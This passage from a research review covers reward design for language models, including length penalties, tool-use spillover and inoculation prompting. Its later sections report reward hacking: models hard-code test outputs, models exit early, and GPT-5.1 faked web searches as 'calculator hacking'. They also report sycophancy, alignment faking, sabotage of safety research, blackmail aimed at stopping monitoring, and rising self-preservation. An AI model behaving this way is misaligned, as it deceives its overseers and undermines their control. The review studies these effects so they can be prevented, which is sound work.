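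Removing the $n/G$ factor from the repair lowered the first model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 26.5% to 21.9%. Keeping the factor but mixing wrong answers back into the length comparison lowered it to 25.4%. According to Peng and colleagues' analysis, mixing in wrong answers should have made the penalty too harsh, but the model wrote longer answers (11,111 tokens against 9,616). These results therefore support scaling the penalty by difficulty more strongly than they support the diluted-baseline explanation, although AIME 2025 has only 30 problems.

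### A lighter penalty on hard questions

Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) test difficulty scaling more directly in *Apriel-Reasoner*. They trained a 15-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, puzzles, instruction following and function calls, with a limit of 16,000 tokens. Their uniform penalty starts at 14,000 tokens and grows steadily to 1 at the limit, so a correct answer of 15,000 tokens earns 0.5 and a wrong one −0.5.

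The scaled version multiplies the penalty on a correct answer by the share of the group's answers that are correct. If one answer in eight is correct, a correct 15,000-token answer earns 0.94 instead of 0.5. Wrong answers and answers cut off at the limit still get the full penalty. The two runs used the same starting model, data and other settings.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Uniform penalty | Scaled penalty |
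|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 73.3% (16,600 tokens) | 71.7% (11,100) | 78.3% (11,300) |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 68.8% (10,500) | 68.9% (4,500) | 69.8% (5,800) |
| MMLU-Pro, many subjects | 76.4% (3,500) | 75.6% (1,500) | 77.3% (1,900) |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 61.4% (14,900) | 67.7% (7,000) | 70.8% (7,400) |

The scaled penalty gave higher accuracy on all four tests but used 2% to 29% more tokens. Pardinas and colleagues grouped the 30 AIME problems by how often the model with the uniform penalty solved them. The five problems it solved between 25% and 75% of the time account for 5.4 of the roughly 6.5 points gained with the scaled penalty. The six hardest added 2.4 points, and the 19 easiest lost 1.3. This resembles the finding that length matters most on partly solvable questions, but five problems is a very small sample. Grouping problems by one model's results also makes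 the other model look better on problems where the first was unlucky.

The penalty seems too narrow to explain all of the shortening. It starts at 14,000 tokens, but answers on MMLU-Pro fell from an average of 3,500 tokens before training to 1,500 with the uniform penalty. Either reinforcement learning shortened these answers by itself, or the policy learned to be brief on long problems and this carried over to short ones through shared parameters. A run without a length penalty could distinguish these explanations, but Pardinas and colleagues do not report one.

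### Measuring which direction helps

Difficulty is only a stand-in for whether longer reasoning helps. He and colleagues instead estimate this for each question during training, with a method called CARE. The model writes 16 answers to a question, and the trainer sorts them by length and compares the accuracy of the eight shortest with that of the eight longest. The sign $d$ is +1 if the longer half is more accurate, −1 if the shorter half is, and 0 if they tie. The reward is

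$$r = c + d\,\frac{L}{L_{\max}}$$

with $L_{\max}$ at 6,144 tokens, the limit during training. This is a need-conditioned reward that can point either way, and it requires no extra samples.

It is also noisy. As with AdaTooler-V's benefit scores, two sets of eight answers often differ by chance, but the errors go in both directions and should mostly cancel out. He and colleagues recalculated the sign from eight of the 16 answers. When the original sign was nonzero, the new one matched it about 74% of the time. But both estimates used some of the same answers, so they would also share chance differences.

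If all 16 answers are correct, $d$ is zero, and the model learns nothing about length from that question. Normalisation therefore can't magnify a small length term in all-correct groups, but CARE also never directly rewards shorter answers on the questions where extra reasoning is most clearly wasted. The agreement figures imply that $d$ was zero on roughly three quarters of the questions or more.

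#### Does correctness stay dominant?

He et al. describe correctness as the principal term and length as secondary. This is true in the sense that a wrong answer never outscores a correct answer to the same question. When $d$ is +1, correct answers earn more than 1 and wrong answers earn at most 1. When $d$ is −1, correct answers earn at least 0 and wrong answers earn less than 0.

The margin can be tiny, though. With $d$ at +1, a wrong answer at the maximum length gets a reward of 1.00, and a correct answer of 100 tokens gets 1.02. A wrong answer can even have a positive advantage, as in this group of four answers, where the longer half is more accurate.

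| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0.16 | −1.05 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | 0.33 | −0.78 |
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | 1.65 | +1.47 |
| Wrong, 6,144 tokens | 1.00 | +0.36 |

Training would make the longest wrong answer more likely. For a given sign, adding 3,000 tokens raises the expected reward by 0.49, as much as a 49-percentage-point gain in accuracy. So the size of the correctness reward does little to limit length.

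The better safeguard is that the trainer recalculates $d$ at every update, so the bonus disappears or becomes a penalty if longer answers stop being more accurate. The large coefficient did no visible harm in the runs by He and colleagues. When they halved the length term to give correctness more relative weight, the average accuracy of their 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 43.8% to 42.2%.

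#### Results

In preliminary runs, He and colleagues used the same length term with a fixed sign on every question. With a uniform penalty, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's answers shortened sharply after about 35 updates, and accuracy fell. The 4-billion-parameter model's answers shortened and then lengthened, mainly because wrong answers grew longer, while an 8-billion-parameter model stayed fairly stable. A uniform bonus pushed answers towards the length limit and made them more repetitive. In two of the three models, only about 35% to 40% of answers then contained a readable final result.

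These runs show that a fixed sign can destabilise training, but He and colleagues did not score the resulting models on their four final tests. They used those tests to compare CARE with ordinary GRPO, ALP and another difficulty-based method, which did worse than ALP. The accuracies below are averages over the four tests and three rounds of evaluation, and the token counts come from the main evaluation.

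| Model size | GRPO | ALP | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 41.5% (9,049 tokens) | 42.1% (9,862) | 43.2% (8,154) |
| 4 billion | 56.3% (7,767) | 55.4% (7,389) | 56.9% (6,907) |
| 8 billion | 59.2% (8,371) | 58.4% (8,292) | 59.8% (7,707) |

CARE had the highest accuracy and the shortest answers at every size. Its lead over GRPO was 1.7, 0.7 and 0.6 points, compared with 2.6, 2.6 and 1.0 in the main evaluation alone. The three rounds resampled answers but did not repeat the training, so the smaller leads could still come from differences between training runs. CARE also used 8% to 11% fewer tokens than GRPO, which is a more consistent difference.

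### Normalising each reward separately

All these methods have to combine a length reward with a correctness reward. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that information is lost when a trainer adds the rewards and then normalises the total. Suppose each answer can earn 1 for being correct and 1 for being short, and a group has two answers. If their totals are 0 and 2, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 (using the sample standard deviation). It gives the same advantages if the totals are 0 and 1, so an answer that is both correct and short gets no more credit than one that is only short.

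GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

$$A_i = \frac{c_i - \text{mean}(c)}{\text{std}(c)} + w\,\frac{s_i - \text{mean}(s)}{\text{std}(s)}$$

Here $s$ is the length reward and $w$ is its weight. The trainer then normalises the sums across the whole batch of questions. Before this batch normalisation, with $w = 1$, totals of 0 and 2 now give −1.41 and +1.41, while totals of 0 and 1 still give −0.71 and +0.71.

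Liu and colleagues also say that their method can learn from a group in which every answer has the same total reward, such as two correct but long answers and one wrong but short one. It can't when there are two equally weighted rewards, because the normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel.

A more useful difference is that GDPO keeps the effect of a reward's weight in a case where GRPO loses it. When all eight answers in a group are correct and two earn a length reward, GRPO gives those two an advantage of +1.73 however small the reward is. GDPO applies the weight after dividing by the group's standard deviation, so a weight of 0.25 reduces the advantage from +1.73 to +0.43. GDPO later divides again, but it uses the spread across the whole batch, so this does not undo the weight for one group.

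Separate normalisation (GDPO) did better than GRPO in most of the paper's comparisons. On a tool-calling test, averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and used the right format 81% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76% with GRPO. When GRPO was run without dividing by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format on this test.

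### Gating compared with a lower weight

Liu and colleagues also compared two ways of making correctness take priority over length. When they had given the correctness and length rewards equal weight in training a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it earned almost the full length reward within about 100 updates, while its correctness fell at first. For the comparison, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a reward for answers of at most 4,000 tokens, and either lowered the weight of that reward or gave it only for correct answers. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, the model's correctness fell only slightly at first and then recovered.

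The table shows average accuracy on five tests, with the share of answers over 4,000 tokens in brackets. Before training, average accuracy was 68.0% and the share of long answers was 54.2%.

| Length weight | GRPO, no gate | GRPO, gated | GDPO, no gate | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.3% (0.9%) | 68.3% (10.7%) | 68.8% (0.2%) | 70.4% (4.9%) |
| 0.75 | 67.8% (1.0%) | 70.0% (14.6%) | 68.7% (0.5%) | 70.4% (12.1%) |
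| 0.5 | 68.7% (0.9%) | 70.4% (17.1%) | 68.6% (0.5%) | 70.8% (12.3%) |
| 0.25 | 68.8% (2.1%) | 70.6% (20.2%) | 69.3% (1.6%) | 71.2% (13.8%) |

Lowering the weight without a gate changed little. Adding the gate raised accuracy in seven of the eight comparisons and left it unchanged in the other, but made long answers more common in all eight.

The break-even points explain much of this. Without a gate, a weight of 0.25 favors a short answer unless it lowers accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. If the model solves a problem 30% of the time with long reasoning, a short answer earns more reward on average as long as it is right more than 5% of the time. With the gate, it has to be right more than 24% of the time. On a problem solved 95% of the time, the thresholds are close, at 70% without the gate and 76% with it. The gate should therefore permit longer answers mainly on hard problems.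 With GRPO and a weight of 0.25, it raised the share of over-length answers from 4.9% to 51.2% on AIME, but only from 0.5% to 6.4% on MATH, an easier test.

The gate's advantage in accuracy may come partly from this extra length. An ungated reward with a weight well below 0.25 might also allow longer answers and recover some accuracy, but Liu and colleagues did not test one. The gated and ungated models closest in length are GDPO with a gate and a weight of 1 (70.4%, with 4.9% of answers too long) and GDPO without a gate and a weight of 0.25 (69.3%, with 1.6%). A fair test would lower the ungated weight until both models wrote answers of the same length, then compare their accuracy.

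## Experiments that measure side effects on other behaviour

Spillover takes two forms. The rewarded behaviour can appear where the developer did not want it, as when a model that learned to search for facts also searches on arithmetic problems. Other behaviour can change along with it, so a model rewarded for sounding confident might become less willing to admit mistakes. Tests on the trained task can miss both, because an unnecessary search often leaves the answer correct and a mathematics benchmark does not measure how a model treats its users.

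### A cue that triggers searching

*Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can learn to use web search for the wrong reason. A 7-billion-parameter model was trained with GRPO on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 maths problems, where a Python interpreter is more useful. The reward depended only on the final answer, with no tool bonus and no KL penalty.

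In each run, the researchers added a cue to every factual question and to none of the maths problems. One cue was an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags, and the others were short labels suggesting a web index or a reference. None of the cues affected whether a question needed a search. After 30 updates, they gave the model new maths problems with and without the cue.

| Cue | DeepMath: searches with cue | Without | GSM8K: searches with cue | Without |
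|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-tag instruction | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Web-index label | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| Reference label | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |

The cues alone had little effect on how often the model searched. Before training, it searched on fewer than 1% of the problems, whether or not a cue was present. After the model was trained on the same questions without cues, adding a cue at test time raised the search rate by less than 2 percentage points.

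Measuring accuracy would hardly have revealed the model's habit of searching. With the web-index label, the model searched on 40.1% of GSM8K problems, but its accuracy was only 1.4 points lower than without the label. The answer-tag instruction lowered GSM8K accuracy from 93.4% to 81.6%, but the model searched on only 9.5% of the problems, so searching cannot explain the whole drop.

The developer in this experiment wants the model to search when a question asks for a fact, but the model partly learned to search when the cue is present. Both rules lead to the same actions on every training question, so the reward did not favor the intended one. A need-conditioned bonus carries the same risk. If most of the questions that earn it come from one dataset with its own format, the policy may learn to use the tool whenever a question has that format.

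Weakening the link between the cue and the factual questions reduced the effect. When 80% or 90% of the cued training questions were factual, the answer-tag instruction raised searching on DeepMath by about 12 points, compared with 21.7 when all of them were. When 70% or fewer were factual, the increase was between 0 and 2.1 points. Yang and colleagues suggest a threshold, but its position is uncertain because they trained one model at each level, and it could differ with a tool bonus.

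#### Which cues the model learned

Putting cues that suggested code on the maths problems did not produce a similar habit of running Python on factual questions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how well the model learned each task. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%. When they swapped the cues, code cues on the factual questions raised searching on maths problems by at most 3.5 points, and search cues on the maths problems had no clear effect on Python use. A strong habit therefore seemed to require both a tool the model had learned to use well and a cue whose meaning suited that tool.

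This fits the earlier analysis of how updates spread, in which training pushes the model more strongly towards a tool the more that tool improves accuracy. But the experiment covers only two tools and one model, and how quickly the model learned them is not the only difference between factual questions and maths problems.

#### A penalty for unnecessary calls

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues had another language model judge each tool call, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for every call it judged unnecessary. Searches on cued maths problems fell to 0.3% or less for all three cues. Accuracy on those problems was higher than without the penalty.

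No training question combined maths with the cue, so the penalty never applied to the case the researchers tested. Its effect must have spread from other questions. The model may have learned to search only for facts, or it may have become less likely to search on any question. The reported tests of the penalty cover only maths problems, so they cannot distinguish these explanations or show whether the model still searched when it needed to.

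The penalty is also so large that a call the judge considers unnecessary is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points. The judge considers a call unnecessary if a competent model could answer without the tool, which may be too strict a standard for a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Changes in other traits

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured how much else changes when a developer targets one trait. They chose 24 traits, including sycophancy, power-seeking, risk-taking and care for the user, and increased each one in up to four ways: asking for it in the system prompt, showing the model eight examples in the prompt, training the model on 50 examples, or using GRPO with the trait's score as the reward. They used two 9-billion-parameter models and one with 120 billion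 parameters, though not every method suited every model.

Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 on each trait. The researchers converted the scores to log-odds, averaged them over the trait's test questions and divided the average by a standard deviation, so they could compare changes in different traits.

The other traits typically moved, up or down, by an average of about a quarter as much as the targeted trait (the median ratio was 0.27). The ratio stayed between 0.20 and 0.31 for every method and type of model. A run that raised its targeted trait by 2 standard deviations would therefore typically move the others by an average of about half a standard deviation. Runs that changed their target more also tended to change other traits more.

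Some of this change was not specific to the target. Hunter and colleagues also trained models on examples chosen to express no particular trait. In one of the 9-billion-parameter models, this shifted traits about half as much as typical spillover did. On average across its targeted supervised runs, that model refused fewer harmful requests and showed less care for users. Its overall drift closely resembled the difference between it and the version from before its developers' final training. Some of the apparent spillover may therefore occur because any further training weakens what the developer taught last. A developer measuring a bonus's side effects should compare the model with a copy trained without the bonus, as well as with the original.

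The researchers ran each combination of trait, method and model only once. The figure of a quarter averages the sizes of changes regardless of direction, so random variation between runs makes it somewhat too high. Some traits, such as power-seeking and acquiring resources, also overlap in meaning, so measuring a change in one partly measures the other.

#### How well researchers could predict the changes

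Hunter and colleagues tested several ways of predicting which traits would change after supervised training. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's predictions and the measured changes, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship.

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same training on other models | 0.71 |
| Asking for the trait in the system prompt | 0.58 |
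| The average change when targeting other traits | 0.58 |
| GRPO for the same trait on the same model | 0.42 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | About 0.35 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's forecast of its own changes | 0.24 |
| The reverse experiment | 0.18 |

The best method for predicting side effects requires training another model, but using a system prompt takes less compute. Before rewarding a style, a developer could ask the untrained model to adopt it and see what else changes. This also predicted GRPO's side effects moderately well (0.52), though repeating GRPO on other models predicted them better (0.63).

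Some side effects would have been hard to predict. Supervised training for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations, and training a model to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations. These are among the largest of several hundred possible effects, so chance probably inflated the estimates. However, both effects appeared in all three models.

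#### How reinforcement learning differed

Reinforcement learning and supervised training caused about the same amount of spillover relative to the intended change, but they often affected different traits. The correlation between their spillover effects was 0.42, which slightly understates their similarity, since even the same method gave correlations of only 0.63 to 0.71 between models.

Part of the difference may come from which model wrote the training answers. Another model, mostly Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the examples for supervised training, while in GRPO the model trained on its own answers. In a separate experiment, a Llama model clearly moved towards the traits of two other models when trained on their ordinary answers, but did not do so reliably with a third. Supervised training for one trait can therefore also teach other habits of the model that wrote the examples.

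The effects of GRPO were also more symmetric. If training for trait A raised trait B, training for B tended to raise A. The reverse experiment predicted spillover with a correlation of 0.56 under GRPO, compared with 0.18 under supervised training. A possible reason follows from how updates spread through shared parameters. Let $J_A$ and $J_B$ be the model's average scores on the two traits. A small step along the gradient of $J_A$ changes $J_B$ by about

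$$\Delta J_B \approx \eta\,\nabla J_A \cdot \nabla J_B$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Swapping A and B leaves the right-hand side the same, so training for B should change A by the same amount. Supervised training follows the gradient of someone else's examples instead of the gradient of the score, so it lacks this symmetry. Real GRPO runs take many steps and rescale the rewards, which would explain why the symmetry is only partial.

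If the pattern holds more widely, a developer could look for risky bonuses by training a test model for an unwanted trait with GRPO and checking which useful traits also increase. However, in these experiments the trait's score was the whole reward. A small bonus added to a task reward may change behaviour less, and the task reward may also change behaviour itself.

### When the model exploits a flaw

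In the trait experiments, the researchers rewarded the behaviour they were trying to increase. Side effects may differ when a model learns to exploit a flaw in the reward.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find flaws in a reward model, which stands in for human judges. The model earned reward for scoring well with the reward model and for evading an exploit detector. The researchers also tested it for sycophancy by checking whether it kept a correct answer when the user disagreed. When they trained it only on coding tasks, where it could write the expected outputs into the program or tamper with the tests, its rate of sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training it only on sycophancy raised its rate of cheating on code from 4.2% to 28.3%.

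These figures compare the trained model with the same model before reinforcement learning, not with a model trained on the same tasks under a reward it could not exploit. Ordinary training on code might also have raised sycophancy, so the comparison does not show how much of the increase came from learning to cheat.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, included that control. They were replicating work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that models that learned to cheat in coding environments also reasoned about harmful goals, sabotaged safety research and pretended to accept their training. Jose and Stastny trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. An honest solution would fail, but the model could pass by exiting before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected outputs. The system prompt hinted at these tricks.

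The study then tested models for unrelated misbehaviour, such as blackmailing someone to stop a monitoring system or framing a colleague for a violation. Models that learned to cheat scored worse on these tests than models trained in a version of the environment without the flaws that allowed cheating, and misbehaviour rose as cheating spread. With five runs per condition, this is fairly good evidence that learning to cheat caused the unrelated misbehaviour in this model, though the study used only one model and one environment.

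Another experiment suggests that these side effects depend on what the model associates with cheating. Jose and Stastny trained the model on invented documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. The model became much more likely to reason that way when it was trained on the documents and also learned to cheat, but not when it did only one of the two.

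An intended bonus therefore differs from an exploited flaw. The text that models learn from presumably links dishonesty with cheating more often than with web search, so the cheating results are not evidence that a search bonus makes a model deceitful. The rewarded behaviour can still spread to other contexts, as creature metaphors did after OpenAI rewarded them, or the model can pick up other habits it associates with that behaviour.

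The two cases can also overlap. The bonus for tool calls in *Screenshots or Tools?* was meant to encourage useful work, but the model also earned it for calls that changed nothing. If a model learned to treat such calls as cheating, the effects on its other behaviour might resemble those of exploiting a flaw. The experiments do not show whether that happens.

### Requesting the unwanted behaviour

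A developer can sometimes limit spillover by changing the training prompts instead of the reward. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and leaves it out when people use the model. This is meant to teach the model to produce the behaviour only when asked. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced the method at the same time, in separate papers both titled *Inoculation Prompting*.

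Tan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. With ordinary training, the model learned to do both. When the training prompt included an instruction to respond in Spanish, the model answered new questions in English capitals 35% or 75% of the time, depending on the wording of the test prompt. When the instruction was to use capitals instead, the model answered in lower-case Spanish at least 96% of the time.

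Researchers also trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, examples of reward hacking, or statements of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. All three made the model give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, so even training on harmless preferences can have wide effects. Adding a prompt during training that called the model a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced those answers, while the model still learned the narrow behaviour.

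Wichers and colleagues tested four kinds of unwanted behaviour: code written only to pass the visible test, agreement with wrong answers, abusive replies, and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. The method reduced each with little loss of the skill the data was meant to teach.

#### Why the request helps

Tan and colleagues propose that the request makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising. The model already expects to show it under that prompt, so training has less reason to change the model in general. Wichers and colleagues put a similar idea into a formula. Let $T^*$ be how often the training answers show the behaviour, and $T_s$ how often the untrained model shows it when the prompt asks for it. The change in behaviour without the request is then

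$$k\,(T^* - T_s)$$

where $k$ is the share of the learned change that carries over to prompts without the request. Suppose every training answer shows the behaviour and $k$ is 0.9. If the request already produces the behaviour 80% of the time, training raises it by only 18 percentage points on ordinary prompts. A request that produces it 10% of the time would leave a rise of 81 points.

The formula implies that a request should protect better if the untrained model follows it more often. Wichers and colleagues found correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 between the two in four of the five cases they tested. In the fifth, the untrained model did not follow any of the requests, so they could not compare the requests this way.

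In an attempt to teach a model empathy without playfulness, asking for playful answers also stopped the model from learning empathy. Playful answers already tended to be empathetic, so a model asked for them had little empathy left to learn.

Under GRPO, a request could also help for a related reason. If the request makes every answer in a group show the behaviour, the bonus cancels out and training no longer favours the behaviour. If only some answers show it, the bonus still favours those answers.

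Part of the benefit may come from training under a fixed prompt, whatever its content, and testing under another, according to work by Riché and Warncke cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026). This cannot be the whole explanation, because both original papers found that irrelevant instructions worked much less well than requests for the behaviour.

### Limits and later tests

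Inoculation relies on the same tendency that caused trouble in *Spurious Tool Use*, where the model linked searching to a feature of the prompt, but with inoculation the developer chooses the feature. The behaviour remains in the model, and the right prompt can bring it back.

Africa and Holmes measured this with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on programs that worked only for the visible tests. The table shows how often the model wrote such programs for new problems.

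| Training | Without the request | With the request |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.5% |
| Without inoculation | 96.3% | 96.1% |
| With inoculation and some clean examples | 4.9% | 75.6% |
| With a new token in place of the request | 4.4% | 29.7% |

Inoculation almost eliminated the behaviour on ordinary prompts, although the clean examples probably contributed. But when a user asked it to cheat, the inoculated model did so more than twice as often as the untrained one. In an attempted remedy (last row), Africa and Holmes taught the model a new token that stood for the behaviour, used it as the training prompt, and removed it before release so that users could not type it. This worked less well for similar programs in another model, and it failed for sycophancy and abusive replies. They conclude that the method hides the behaviour instead of deleting it.

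Prompts that don't request bad behaviour can also trigger it. Tan and colleagues found that the inoculated model could still give harmful answers when told that it writes secure code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) likewise reports that inoculated GPT-4.1 models gave misaligned answers under a harmless system prompt. A test without a system prompt can therefore make such a model look safer than it will be in use.

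The effect also depends on the exact wording of the instruction. In experiments by Wichers and colleagues, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's answer was correct reduced sycophancy, but telling it to "respond" that way was much less effective. Preliminary runs suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. The developer has to know in advance which behaviour to request, so this method can't be used against side effects that nobody has thought of.

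Both original papers used only supervised training. Later tests with reinforcement learning have had mixed results. Jose and Stastny told their model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. It still learned to cheat, but its scores for wider misbehaviour stayed close to those of models that never cheated. They note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in another replication that used different models.

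The message apparently has to be in the training prompt. Jose and Stastny instead trained the model, before it learned to cheat, on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a helpful way to find flaws. Its statements about cheating became more favourable, but after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had not been trained on the documents.

It is unclear whether inoculation prevents the cheating itself. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated almost every time during reinforcement learning with an added instruction, and hardly at all when tested without it. But they may have cheated less partly because the instruction was no longer there to draw attention to the loophole. Africa and Holmes cite other work that found only partial protection against reward hacking. They also report that Anthropic has used inoculation in training Claude models.

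None of these experiments used inoculation to limit the effects of a bonus for behaviour the developer wanted. With a search bonus, if every training prompt asked for a search, the model might learn to search only on request and fail to search when a question needed it. The method suits side effects the developer never wants, such as a verbal habit that comes with a rewarded style.

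## What developers have reported from released models

A verbal habit of this kind spread through several of OpenAI's models in 2025 and 2026. In April 2026 OpenAI published an account of how it began and why it was hard to remove.

### Creature words

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to include those words. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increase did not seem alarming at the time. Mentions of these creatures rose again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked for a cause.

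The Nerdy personality, which users could select, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions, so its responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. The personality's system prompt asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference but not why the words became more common from one model to the next.

OpenAI then used Codex to compare answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

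Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that some tasks tend to produce both goblins and high scores. But an answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways, and the higher score may come from that playfulness. OpenAI could easily test this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the answer again. The distinction matters less for how the habit spreads, because if goblins usually accompany the style that earns the reward, training makes them more common either way.

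### A reward for one prompt, a habit on all of them

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. To find out whether the habit of using creature words was limited to those answers, the company tracked how often the words appeared during training, both with and without that prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

Suppose the share of answers mentioning goblins tripled both with the Nerdy prompt, from 1% to 3%, and without it, from 0.01% to 0.03%. In the simple policy whose log-odds are $s + t_x$, raising the shared part $s$ multiplies the rate of any rare habit by about the same factor on every prompt. If the model had learned to connect goblins with the Nerdy prompt, $t_x$ would have risen for that prompt, and the rate there would have grown by a larger factor. So although OpenAI gave the reward only with the Nerdy prompt, the prompt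 hardly limited where the model applied what it learned. Other rewards probably did little to stop this, since mentioning a goblin seldom makes an ordinary answer wrong.

OpenAI also describes how the habit could spread through reused outputs. The reward made playful answers more common, and some of them mentioned creatures. OpenAI later used some of the model's answers as examples for supervised training, which made the model even more likely to use those words. Reinforcement learning after that would start from a higher rate of creature mentions, even if the reward stayed the same. In the supervised training data for GPT-5.5, OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

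Reusing a model's answers as training data can also separate a habit from the prompt that produced it. If a developer keeps a Nerdy answer that mentions creatures but drops the Nerdy prompt, supervised training presents such mentions as part of the model's ordinary style. Inoculation prompting instead ties the behaviour to a prompt. OpenAI does not specify in its account whether it kept the original prompts with the reused answers.

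### The repair, and why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4's answers dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward from training and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more often than GPT-5.4 did.

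Employees noticed the goblin references as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. The instruction forbids the model from mentioning six named creatures, or animals in general, unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request, The Decoder reported in *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. This suppresses the words in one product without changing what the model has learned. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the references back.

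The habit appeared in a model that never had the Nerdy personality, which is strong evidence that it spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. The evidence that the Nerdy reward caused the spread is good but indirect. Both rates could have risen for a shared reason, such as another reward that favoured playful answers everywhere. OpenAI changed the reward and the data together, so a later fall in mentions would not show which change mattered more.

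A controlled test would train copies of one model on the same prompts and vary only the reward and the reused answers. The reused answers would come from a model already trained with the Nerdy reward.

| Nerdy reward | Reused Nerdy answers | What the run would measure, on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | How far creature words rise for other reasons |
| Yes | No | Spread during reinforcement learning |
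| No | Yes | Spread through supervised training |
| Yes | Yes | Whether the two effects strengthen each other |

Each run would need a few repeats to show how much the rates vary by chance, and this would be very expensive at the scale of GPT-5.5. Runs on a much smaller model could at least show whether each route works, but not how much it contributed in OpenAI's case.

### A browser used as a calculator

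GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and considers it a form of reward hacking. In a 2025 post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Williams, Raymond and Carroll traced it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web.

A reward of this kind is the same for a calculation in the browser as for a real search. Requiring a correct answer would not have removed the incentive, because the arithmetic is usually right. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) calls the behaviour "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The name suggests a second incentive, since a model that has only done a calculation has no sources to cite.

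OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour the company measured across four releases. The GPT-5.2 system card reports that deception of all kinds fell from 7.7% of production traffic with GPT-5.1 to 1.6% with GPT-5.2. That measure also includes invented facts, false claims about tools and other behaviour, so it does not show how much of the fall came from fixing calculator hacking.

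In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues still found the habit, at 11.0 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2 and 35.2 for GPT-5.4. The samples held about 200,000 and 700,000 conversations, or roughly 22 and 246 cases, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The behaviour is still rare in GPT-5.4, at about one turn in 2,800.

The paper does not explain the increase. The bug may have left a habit that later training strengthened, or GPT-5.4 may have had more occasions to use the browser. Reused outputs could have carried the habit forward, as they did with the goblins, but OpenAI reports no evidence of this for the calculator. The rates also depend on how another model, GPT-5 Thinking, classified each answer and its reasoning.

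#### Predicting the rate before release

The researchers had tried to forecast these rates. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply from each and had the new model write one instead. They graded the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they graded real conversations in the same way and compared the results.

Williams and colleagues made their largest error on calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, where they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, about a twentieth of the real rate. They also predicted a fall from GPT-5.2, when the rate actually rose. When they had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again in the simulation, the results still differed from those in production, so the main problem was the simulated environment and not a change in what users asked. They suspect that the main fault was a sampling pipeline that differed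 from the one users' requests go through, and they have since corrected it.

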